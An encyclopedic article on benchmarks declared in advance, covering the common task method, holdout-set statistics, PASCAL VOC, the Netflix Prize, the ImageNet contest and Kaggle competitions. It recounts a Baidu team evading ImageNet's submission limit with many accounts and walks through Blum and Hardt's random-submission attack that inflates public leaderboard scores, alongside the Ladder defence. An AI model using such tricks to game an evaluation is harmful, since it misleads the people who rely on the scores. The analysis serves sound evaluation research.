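# Benchmarks Declared in Advance as Measures of AI Progress: ImageNet, Kaggle and the Winograd Schema Challenge

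## What it means to declare a benchmark in advance

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring method that researchers use to compare computer systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the word to an older practice in computing, in which buyers ran the same program on several machines to decide which one to purchase. Declaring a benchmark in advance means settling the questions, the scoring rule and sometimes a pass mark before anyone knows how the systems will do. People who disagree about how fast AI is advancing can then agree on what would count as evidence, and neither side can change the standard after seeing the results. Three tests from about 2010 became models for this practice: the ImageNet contest in image recognition, the prediction competitions on the website Kaggle, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of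 language understanding.

### Demonstrations and promises

Claims of progress in AI used to rest on demonstrations and plans, both of which were easy to reinterpret afterwards. One well-known plan is *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a July memo to colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It proposed that a group of summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". The program would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", and eventually name the objects. In July the group would work on scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it would move on to cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups.

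This plan is fairly detailed and assigns jobs to named people, but it has no set of test pictures, no measure of error and no score at which the work would count as done. If the program had named six out of ten objects on somebody's desk by September, one reader of the memo could have called that a landmark and another a failure, and nothing in the memo would have settled their disagreement.

Speech recognition had the same problem. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, complained in a letter to an acoustics journal that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the IBM engineer who did much to change this, Liberman credits Pierce's letter and an earlier report by a committee he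 led with halting most American research on speech recognition and machine translation.

Jelinek's group at IBM responded to the complaint by comparing rival algorithms on the same training and test material, with a measure of error that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and extended the idea from algorithms to whole research groups. Every site in the programme worked on the same task and accepted the same automatic score. Liberman calls this the "common task method"; others call it the common task framework.

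According to Liberman, DARPA's first motive was to persuade sceptics that the money would not be spent on glamour and deceit. Some researchers said the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. They came to accept it because newcomers could now enter the field with a ready-made task and data, and because small yearly gains gave DARPA progress to show when it asked for more funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, go further and say that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

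These recollections come from people who lived through the change, and the side they describe won. Still, they fit what older researchers said in interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language technology. Those researchers remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables and a group proved its worth with a "toy" demonstration. One of them summed up DARPA's attitude under a director who arrived in 2001 as "show me the metrics".

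Machine learning also moved this way in the late 1980s. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine, for anyone to download, and DARPA's speech research produced TIMIT, a shared set of recordings. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, dates the custom of treating a dataset as a benchmark to these years.

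### The four parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what scores can prove, divides a predictive benchmark into four parts. The learning problem defines what a system must predict and from what. The standard dataset is split into a training set, from which systems learn, and a holdout set (or test set), which is used only for scoring. The metric turns a system's predictions into a number, and a public leaderboard ranks the systems by that number.

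Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, and the metric is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Researchers call the benchmark saturated because it no longer separates the best systems from one another. It once did, and for some years researchers used it to test new methods.

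The holdout set is the most important part of the benchmark. A program that merely stored every training image with its label would get a perfect score on the training set but be useless on a new digit, so the organisers keep some examples back for testing. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that "anything goes" on the training set and only the test set decides the ranking. A method can therefore be scored even if nobody approves of it or understands it.

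The reasoning behind this can be written down. Let f be the system, and let the holdout set contain n examples, each a pair of an input x and its correct answer y. A loss function ℓ measures how bad one prediction is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *empirical error* is the average loss on the holdout set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

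With the simple loss, that is just the share of wrong answers. What a researcher wants to know, though, is how the system would do on fresh examples from the same source. This is the *expected error*:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here (X, Y) is a random draw from that source, and E is the average over all possible draws. Nobody has all the examples, so nobody can calculate R(f) directly. The holdout method estimates it by calculating R̂(f).

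Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the estimate is sound:

1. The test data are independent of the systems. A system that has seen the answers in training breaks this condition. So, less obviously, does a researcher who scores a hundred versions on the same test set and keeps the best one, because part of that version's lead is luck.
2. The test examples are independent draws from one distribution, and it is the distribution that the researcher wants to learn about. A test set of holiday photographs gives an estimate for holiday photographs.
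3. The test set is large enough for the average to settle down.

The conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. For instance, some reuse of a test set does not necessarily ruin the estimate, but it can make the guaranteed margin of error much wider, so a larger test set is needed to compensate.

### How large is large enough

For a score that counts right and wrong answers, the third condition comes down to one formula. If a system gets a proportion p of n questions wrong (or right, it makes no difference), the standard error of that figure is

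√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates, if the first two conditions hold. An error rate of 5% on 100,000 images has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, and a score of 58% on 60 questions has a standard error of about 6.4 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the result. That puts the true error rate in the first case between roughly 4.9% and 5.1%, and the true score in the second between about 46% and 71%. If each of the 60 questions has two possible answers, a score of 58% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

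The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so the organisers would need 6,000 questions to cut the second margin to a tenth of its size.

Small tests also make pass marks unreliable. Suppose the pass mark is 90% on 60 questions, or 54 correct answers. A system whose true rate is 85% should fail, but it would pass by luck about 18% of the time. If several such systems enter, or one enters several times, a false pass becomes likely. Benchmark designers can still use pass marks, but they have to choose the number of questions with the pass mark in mind.

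### Five things that can be fixed beforehand

In medicine and psychology, "pre-registered" has a fairly strict meaning: researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data. People use the word loosely for AI benchmarks, where it can mean much less, so it helps to ask about five things separately.

The first thing to declare is the *questions*, or at least a procedure for producing them. The Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and guesses which is which, leaves the questions open until the conversation starts. The second is the *scoring rule* for turning answers into a number. These two are enough for everyone to agree on who came first and by how much.

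People can still disagree about what the result means unless the organisers set a *pass mark*, a score that counts as success whoever reaches it. A *deadline* makes failure possible, because without one a person who predicted success can always say that it is still coming. A *judge* decides cases that the rules do not cover, such as an entrant who may have seen the test answers.

Many benchmarks set only the questions and the scoring rule in advance. This is enough to run a competition but not to settle a dispute about whether machines can now do something, because both sides can still decide afterwards which score would have convinced them.

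### PASCAL VOC and the Netflix Prize

Two contests of the 2000s came just before the tests of 2010, and they fixed different amounts in advance.

PASCAL VOC was a yearly image-recognition contest that began in 2005 under a European research network. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2009) describes its two main tasks, which were to decide whether a photograph contains an object of a given class, such as a dog or a bus, and to draw a box around each object of that class. The number of classes grew from four to twenty by 2007. The organisers supplied the images, the labels and the scoring software, and set a deadline each year. They set no pass mark because they aimed to measure the state of the art.

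Their troubles illustrate the conditions for a sound estimate. For the 2007 round they downloaded 500,000 photographs from Flickr, using search words chosen to bring in cluttered everyday scenes as well as pictures of single objects, and removed duplicates. But they downloaded the photographs in January, and Flickr listed recent pictures first, so the dataset had an unusual number of Christmas trees. The next year they added random dates to the searches.

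Keeping the test independent took the organisers more work, because they had to label new photographs every year to keep the answers secret until each contest was over. The labelling took about 700 hours for 2008, according to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, a set of slides from that period by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues. Changing the test set each year also made it hard to tell whether methods were improving, since a higher score might only mean easier pictures. The slides raise the question of whether to stop collecting test data. A fixed test set would make scores comparable over time, but it would gradually become a less reliable test.

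The Netflix Prize fixed much more in advance. The film-rental company offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Under the published rules (Netflix, 2006), entrants received more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by some 480,000 customers, and had to predict a further 2.8 million that the company withheld. The metric was the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower scores were better. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the ratings that would decide the prize, so the pass mark was 90% of that, or 0.8572.

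Netflix randomly divided the withheld ratings into two halves and told nobody which ratings were in which half. It published each team's score on the "quiz" half so that everyone could follow the competition. It kept the scores on the "test" half secret, and only those counted for the prize. A team could submit repeatedly and adjust its method to the quiz scores, but any gains from fitting chance patterns in the quiz half would not carry over to the test half. Kaggle later used public and private leaderboards in its competitions on the same principle.

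The rules also named a judging panel of Netflix engineers and outside experts to check that the winner's code could have produced the predictions. The deadline was the least definite part of the rules, since the contest would run until somebody won and Netflix could cancel it after 2 October 2011. Once a team passed the mark on the quiz half, the other teams had thirty days to beat that team.

That happened in June 2009. When the thirty days ran out, a team called The Ensemble led the public ranking with 0.8553, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos stood at 0.8554. On the hidden half both scored 0.8567. The rules awarded a tie to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which had submitted about twenty minutes before The Ensemble, won the million dollars. Without a written tie-break there would have been a dispute, and The Ensemble would have won if the prize had depended on the visible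 scores.

### What a score stands for

Netflix wanted to recommend films that people would enjoy, and it used the prediction of star ratings as a *proxy task*, a narrow task that stands in for a broader ability that is hard to test directly. Most benchmarks are proxy tasks. ImageNet has served as a proxy for progress in image recognition in general, though strictly it measures how well a system sorts one collection of photographs into one list of classes.

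Whether a proxy deserves this trust depends on its *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where people have long argued over what intelligence tests measure. The holdout method cannot establish construct validity, because even a large, secret and perfectly random test set shows only how a system will do on more questions of the same kind. The PASCAL VOC organisers raised this problem when they asked whether the systems had learned to recognise objects or the scenes around them. A program that labels a photograph "boat" whenever it contains water can score quite well on photographs of boats.

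Low scores need equally careful interpretation. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers tried to predict outcomes for American fifteen-year-olds from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 entries reached 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. Lives may be hard to predict, or the survey may have been too small or missed facts that mattered. The contest results alone were not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

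## The ImageNet contest, 2009 to 2017

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented at a computer-vision conference in 2009. From 2010 to 2017 its makers used part of it for a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. The organisers copied much of the design from PASCAL VOC but used far more images and classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the first five years, lists 19,737 images in 20 classes for PASCAL VOC in 2010 and 1,461,406 images in 1,000 classes for the first ImageNet contest.

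### Building the dataset

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" comes under "dog". They wanted pictures for most English nouns. By August 2014 they had about 14.2 million images for 21,841 sets, an average of 650 each.

To find candidates, they entered the words of each set into several image search engines. A search engine usually returned no more than a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they added more queries. For the whippet, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

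Search results contain many wrong pictures, and a few researchers could not have checked millions of results, so the makers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a batch of candidate images with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers judged each image, and the makers kept it only if a convincing majority voted for it.

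Some categories needed more votes than others, since fewer people can recognise a Burmese cat than a cat. For each category, the makers first asked at least ten workers to vote on a sample of images. They used those votes to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the category, given a particular pattern of yes and no votes. They then collected votes on every remaining image until this estimate passed a threshold they had set beforehand.

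An independent group later checked a sample of categories from the mammal and vehicle branches and found 99.7% of the images correctly labelled. The organisers also went through 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five wrong labels, about the same error rate. Both checks covered only whether the labelled object was in the picture, so a photograph labelled "strawberry" could pass even if it also contained an apple.

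### What the organisers fixed beforehand

The organisers chose 1,000 categories for the contest, none of which contained another. In 2010 they drew them at random from the categories then available and removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they added a task that required drawing a box around the object, which made no sense for categories such as "New Zealand beach", and they replaced 321 categories. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and they did not change the list after that. Scores from 2012 onwards are therefore for the same test, but comparisons with scores from 2010 and 2011 are less exact.

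From 2012 the data consisted of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. A validation set is a labelled set that entrants use to compare versions of a system before submitting one. The training images came from ImageNet. For the validation and test sets, the organisers gathered new photographs by the same method, removed any that duplicated training images, and divided the rest at random between the two sets.

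The organizers published the test images but kept the labels hidden. They had considered publishing the labels too, but entrants could then have fitted their systems to the answers. They had also considered withholding the images, but they would then have had to run every entrant's software themselves, which was not feasible with a test of this size. They released the 2010 test labels after that year's contest but have kept the later ones hidden.

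The calendar for the first contest, as ImageNet (2010) announced it on the contest's website, shows the order in which the pieces became public:

- On 18 March the organisers announced the contest.
- On 3 May they released the training and validation data, together with software that computed the error score.
- On 16 June they released the test images without labels.
- On 8 August they opened the server for submissions.
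- On 30 August, at 4:59 in the afternoon Pacific time, they closed it.
- On 3 September they published the full results, and on 11 September they discussed them at a workshop in Crete.

The server was due to open with the test images in June but opened late, and the organisers extended the deadline once. These delays did not change the categories, the images or the scoring software, all of which the entrants had before anyone had results.

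The organisers thus declared a metric and a date and judged the entries, but nobody specified an error rate at which computers would count as able to recognise objects. ImageNet gives the organisers' aims as comparing progress across a wider variety of objects and measuring how far computer vision had come in indexing large collections of images. The date determined which entries counted that year and was not a prediction of when machines would succeed.

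### Top-5 error

Each system named up to five categories for each image, and the organisers counted the image as correct if the true label was among them. The share of images that a system got wrong is its top-5 error. For N test images,

error = (1/N) · Σ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N

Here Cᵢ is the true label of image i, and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the system's five guesses. The function d is 0 if a guess matches the label and 1 otherwise. Taking the minimum over the five guesses means one match is enough.

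Suppose a photograph shows a strawberry next to a green apple, and its label is "strawberry". A system guesses "Granny Smith", "fig", "strawberry", "lemon" and "pomegranate", in that order. The five values of d are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The minimum is 0, so the system makes no error on this image. If only the first guess counted, the error would be 1, even though there is a Granny Smith in the picture.

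The organisers allowed five guesses because each image had only one label, as labelling every object would have cost too much. When an image showed several objects, a system could not determine which one the workers had been asked about. With five guesses, it could name both the apple and the strawberry without a penalty. The rule also makes the test easier where there is no such ambiguity. For an image of a single terrier, a system can list five breeds of terrier and be right if any one of them matches the label.

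The organisers tried two other measures in the early contests. Top-1 error counts only the most confident guess. Hierarchical error is larger the further apart the two categories are in WordNet, so mistaking one breed of dog for another carries a smaller penalty than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error because it was the simplest.

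A system that named five of the 1,000 categories at random would have a top-5 error of 99.5%. The winners of the 2010 contest, a team from the electronics company NEC and two American universities, had an error of 28.2%. The next team, XRCE from the Xerox research centre in Europe, had 33.6%. One entry had an error of 98.8%, little better than chance.

### AlexNet in 2012

Most leading entries up to 2012 worked in roughly the same way. A program first described small patches of the image with hand-designed formulas such as SIFT, which records the directions in which brightness changes across a patch. It then summarised all the patches in one long list of numbers; the University of Oxford's 2012 entry made its list by joining two lists of about 135,000 numbers each. Finally, a fairly simple classifier used the training images' labels, which the earlier steps had not used, to learn which lists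 belonged to which category.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered as team SuperVision with a system later called AlexNet. It was a deep convolutional neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units, and it learned every layer from labelled images. According to the team's description in the results from ImageNet (2012), it took the raw red, green and blue pixel values as input. The first five layers were convolutional, which means that each applied the same small filters at every position in the image, so the network did not have to learn separately what an ear looks like in each corner. After some of these layers, the network kept only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which shrank the data and made exact positions matter less. In the last three layers, every unit was connected to every unit in the previous layer.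 These layers combined the results and produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, and the network's guesses were the five most probable categories.

The network had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers, nearly fifty for every training image, so it could easily have memorised the training data. To prevent this, the team relied mainly on dropout, a recent technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the others cannot depend on them. They also used units whose output keeps growing as their input grows, because these train faster, and trained the network on two graphics processors for about a week.

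SuperVision's top-5 error was 16.4% with the supplied training images and 15.3% in a second entry that used extra ones. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had 26.2%, which means it got about 9,750 more of the 100,000 test images wrong than SuperVision's 16.4% entry. Oxford followed with 27.0% and XRCE, the 2011 winner, with 27.1%, so the three best conventional teams were within one percentage point of each other. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the test images. The intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for SuperVision and 25.7% to 26.7% for ISI, so luck in the choice of test images does not explain the gap.

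SuperVision also won the task of drawing a box around the object, with an error of 34.2% against Oxford's 50.0% when both used the supplied data. Its method for placing the box was less sophisticated than its rivals' methods.

Many computer-vision researchers had doubted that neural networks could compete on large collections of varied photographs. The contest result was harder for them to dismiss than a demonstration in Toronto would have been, because they could not say that the pictures were easy or that the network had memorised them. Their own methods had just scored about 27% on the same test images, the Toronto team had not chosen those images, and only the organisers had the labels. The rules in ImageNet (2012) had also been public since before the contest, and they closely followed those of the two previous years. Researchers who had taken part could not reject the result without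 rejecting a test they had accepted when they entered.

Researchers' next contest entries are better evidence of a change of mind than their later recollections. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years together, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. The Oxford group, which had come third in 2012 with hand-designed features, came second in 2014 with a neural network of up to 19 layers. Some teams may have switched only because they wanted to win, but even they risked a year's work on the new method.

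The contest results could not establish why AlexNet won. AlexNet's network depth, use of dropout, graphics processors and training set size all differed from what earlier researchers had used or been able to use, and a single score is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### The winning errors

The table below gives the winner's top-5 error for each year. Where the organisers separated entries trained only on the supplied images from those that also used outside data, the table uses the former. The figures for 2010 and for 2012 to 2014 are the organisers' own, and the other four are commonly quoted figures. The source for XRCE's win in 2011 is ImageNet (2011).

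| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning team and method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | NEC-UIUC, hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% (commonly quoted) | XRCE, hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | SuperVision, deep neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Clarifai, several deep networks averaged |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet, deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% (commonly quoted) | |
| 2016 | 3.0% (commonly quoted) | |
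| 2017 | 2.25% (commonly quoted) | |

The winning error rate on the same test images fell by a factor of 2.4 between 2012 and 2014. In 2014 the GoogLeNet team, whose network has the same name, had an error rate of 6.7%, beating Oxford's 7.3%, and their 99.9% confidence intervals did not overlap.

Accuracy varied widely among the 1,000 categories, which the overall average does not show. For each category, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014. By this optimistic measure, 121 categories, including "red fox" and "stingray", had no errors, but accuracy on the hardest was only 59%. The hard categories included shiny or transparent objects, such as hooks and water bottles, and highly varied scenes, such as restaurants. The organisers concluded in 2014 that the test was far from saturated.

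The ImageNet organisers also found some evidence on whether systems recognised objects or their surroundings, a question the PASCAL VOC organisers had raised. They compared categories by the object's real-life size, after adjusting for how much of the picture it filled. Systems correctly named very large things, such as mosques and steel bridges, 96.4% of the time, more often than small ones. But when systems also had to draw a box around the object, they succeeded with very large things only 73.4% of the time, the lowest rate for any size. The organisers inferred that very large objects tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help a system name an object without locating it.

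### The human comparison

By 2014 the best error rate was low enough that people wanted to know how it compared with a person's. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a person a test image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures from the training set. The person could scroll or search the list and, like the systems, picked five categories.

Untrained people found this very hard, mainly because they did not know which categories existed. The organisers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised. One trained on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8%. The other trained on only 100 images and labelled 258 test images, with an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to notice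 that the right category was on the list.

The figure of 5.1% soon became known as human performance, and companies began to report results below it. The Register (2015) reported that Microsoft claimed an error rate of 4.94%, Google 4.8% and the Chinese search company Baidu 4.58%. Readers could easily conclude from these figures that computers now saw better than people.

That conclusion was weak, first because the 5.1% was one person's error rate. The standard error for 5.1% on 1,500 images is about 0.57 percentage points, so the 95% range for that person's true error rate runs from roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, which includes all three companies' figures. The other annotator, who had less practice, had an error rate more than twice as high, so the human figure depended heavily on how long the annotator had studied the list.

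The first annotator and GoogLeNet also tended to make different kinds of mistake. Of the annotator's 76 errors, 28 were confusions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and 18 came from not realising that a category was available. A dog breeder would have avoided some of the confusions, and more practice would have prevented some of the oversights. GoogLeNet made few mistakes of these kinds. It failed more often on small or thin objects, on photographs with colour filters, and on drawings, toys and statues, which gave the annotator almost no trouble. A system could therefore make fewer errors than the annotator by distinguishing more breeds of dog, while still failing on pictures that people find easy to identify.

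Russakovsky and colleagues also took the 204 images that both people had labelled and counted an image as correct if either person was right. The human error rate fell to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This is not a fair baseline either, because two people with five guesses each have ten between them. But it suggests that people's errors on this test depended partly on who was labelling.

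The later winning error rates of 3.6% and below are too far under the human rate of 5.1% for sampling error to explain the difference. They support only the narrow claim that the systems beat one practised person at choosing among these 1,000 labels for photographs of this kind. The organisers measured the human rate in the fifth year of the contest, and others made it the mark to beat only afterwards.

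### The Baidu case

After each contest the organisers left a server running so that researchers could keep testing their systems against the hidden labels. They limited each team to two submissions a week to discourage them from tuning their systems to the test. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that they had never had a problem with anyone abusing the server.

On 19 May 2015 the organisers announced that one group, which they did not name, had used several accounts to evade the submission limit (ImageNet, 2015). On 2 June they identified the group as a team from Baidu (ImageNet, 2015). Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015 the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in one five-day stretch in March. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

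The organisers explained that this mattered because the team could report whichever version happened to do best and could use the test results to decide what to work on next, which was the validation set's purpose. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) quotes Matthew Zeiler, the head of Clarifai, saying that this was "exactly why there is a held-out test set" on a separate server.

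The standard error of Baidu's score is about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 versions were equally good and their luck were independent, the best would score about 0.18 points better than its true level through luck alone. Baidu led Google by 0.22 points. Versions of one system tend to fail on the same images, so the real effect of luck was probably smaller than 0.18 points, but it was still large enough to matter when the lead was so narrow. This rough calculation leaves out anything the team gained by using the test results to guide its research.

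Ren Wu, who led the team, first apologised for what he called a mistake but later denied any wrongdoing. The rule on the server's page was "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". In a defence that dswalter quotes in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, Wu argued that "you" meant a person, not a team. His paper had five authors, so by his count they could have submitted about 260 times. The blogger replied that this reading would let a team get more attempts by adding members, and that no other team seemed to have read the rule this way. Wu's reading also does little to explain why five people had 30 accounts.

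The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's. They also asked the team to stay away from the server and the contest for twelve months, because any new system might build on what the team had learned from the test. Press reports often called this request a ban. The twelve months covered the whole of the 2015 contest, which opened for submissions on 2 November and released results on 10 December, according to ImageNet (2015). Baidu dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". The company also introduced staff training and a panel to advise its engineering teams, according to CIO's *Baidu fires researcher involved in AI contest flap*.

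The rules worked only partly in this case. The organisers had a written limit on submissions and a record of them, and they acted within days of noticing the irregularities. But they took more than five months to notice, because nothing in the system stopped one team from opening 30 accounts. The wording of the limit was also open to dispute, and the organisers had to decide on a penalty afterwards.

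### The last contest

By 2017 the contest had three tasks: locating objects from the 1,000 categories, detecting every object of 200 kinds in still images, and doing the same for 30 kinds in video. The rules in ImageNet (2017) allowed each team up to five entries per task, each with a different algorithm, and changing an algorithm's settings did not count as a new algorithm. The organisers had added new test images for detection, but the 1,000-category task still used the 2012 data, so researchers had tested six years of systems on the same 100,000 photographs.

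The organisers announced the final results on 17 July 2017. On 26 July, the day of the last workshop, they wrote that they were "passing the baton to Kaggle", which would host all three tasks from then on. They kept the old evaluation server for the classification test, with its limit of two submissions a week.

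## Kaggle competitions, 2010 to 2026: a hidden final score

Kaggle, a website owned by Google, has hosted prediction competitions since 2010. It took over the ImageNet tasks in 2017 and has also hosted the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) counted 5,673 completed competitions by May 2024. All but 586 were community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly. Unlike ImageNet, which measured progress on much the same problem for eight years, a Kaggle competition usually takes up a new problem and lasts a few months.

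### How a competition runs

The sponsor of a Kaggle competition supplies a question, a dataset and usually prize money. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, ran a competition from 28 December 2018 to 28 March 2019 with 100,000 ringgit in prizes. Entrants had to predict from pet listings how quickly somebody would adopt each animal. About 2,000 teams took part, according to PetFinder.my (2019).

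Before a competition starts, the organisers choose a metric and divide the data. Entrants get the training examples with their answers and the test examples without them. As in the Netflix Prize, the organisers then secretly and randomly split the test set into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard scores, and a private part, which decides the winners. Each team submits predictions for the whole test set, and Kaggle reveals the private scores after the deadline (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019).

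Many competitions allow five submissions a day, so a team may have hundreds by the end. It has to choose which ones will count without seeing any private scores. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2020 contest in which each team could choose two. The obvious choice is the submission with the best public score, though some of that score may be due to luck.

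The private ranking shows which predictions scored best on the hidden data by the contest's metric. Sponsors seldom set a pass mark, so the ranking doesn't show whether anyone has solved the problem. Even the order of the leaders can be largely due to chance. In *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, Blum and Hardt (2015) compared the top ten entries on the public leaderboard of a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs. They used the contest's 8,400 private examples and corrected for the number of comparisons. Only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the one ranked first.

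The winning method may also fail to answer the sponsor's real question. PetFinder.my wanted to know how shelters could improve their listings. A program can predict quite accurately that a listing will do badly without showing which change would help, and Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that this made the winning entries harder to use.

### Why a visible score can mislead

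The holdout method requires test data that are independent of the systems being tested. Each score shown on a public leaderboard weakens that independence, because the entrant learns something about the hidden answers and can use it in the next submission. The resulting gain in score, which disappears on fresh examples, is called adaptive overfitting.

Blum and Hardt showed how far this can go with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the test set has 12,000 questions with yes-or-no answers, of which 4,000 are public and 8,000 private. The entrant then takes three steps:

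1. Submit 800 lists of random answers. Their public scores average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/4,000), or about 0.79 percentage points.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%, which will be about 400 of them. The upper half of a bell curve has an average about 0.8 standard errors above the middle, so the kept lists average about 50.6%.
3. Combine the kept lists by majority vote. If most of them answer "yes" to a question, answer "yes".

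By voting, the entrant turns a 0.6-point lead obtained by guessing into a lead of about ten points. Each kept list has a 50.63% chance of being right on a public question, so on average 202.5 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right when more than 200 votes are, which happens for about 60% of the public questions.

The combined list still scores about 50% on the private questions. The public scores contained no information about those answers, so the kept lists do no better on them than the discarded ones. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public and 8,000 private labels, and the public score rose steadily while the private score stayed near 50%.

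For k submissions and n public labels, the gain in this example is roughly 0.225 × √(k/n) as long as it is small, so doubling it takes four times as many submissions. With a limit of five submissions a day, 800 submissions would take 160 days, but a team could still make about 450 in a three-month contest, enough for a false gain of about 7.5 points. Kaggle also rounded its scores, but only to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works unless scores are rounded more coarsely than about 1/√n, which is about 1.6 points for 4,000 labels.

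An entrant would gain only temporary fame from this attack, because the private score decides the prize. The attack matters more when researchers repeatedly submit to a single hidden test set, since the score they see is also the final one. ImageNet's server worked this way and limited teams to two submissions a week.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a rule that displays less information. It uses the error R̂(f) on the public labels, where lower is better, and a step size η that the organiser chooses.

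1. Start with no best score, which in the algorithm means setting R₀ to infinity.
2. When submission fₜ arrives, calculate R̂(fₜ) but do not display it yet.
3. If R̂(fₜ) is below the displayed best, Rₜ₋₁, by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best, Rₜ.
4. Otherwise display the old best again.

Suppose the step is 0.01 and the displayed error is 0.30. An entry with an error of 0.295 or 0.45 gets the reply 0.30, while one with an error of 0.284 gets 0.28. The entrant cannot tell a slightly lucky list from a slightly unlucky one, and the attack depends on telling them apart.

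The guarantee covers only the best entry so far. If R(f) is an entry's expected error on fresh examples, Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as

max over t of | min(R(f₁), …, R(fₜ)) − Rₜ |

Leaderboard error is the largest gap, at any time in the contest, between the displayed best score and the true error of the best entry. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder with a suitable step size η keeps this error below a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability, however the entrant chooses the submissions. This bound grows only with the logarithm of k, while under Kaggle's ordinary rule the error can grow with the square root of k. They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below a constant times √(log k/n), which leaves a gap between the Ladder's guarantee and this lower limit.

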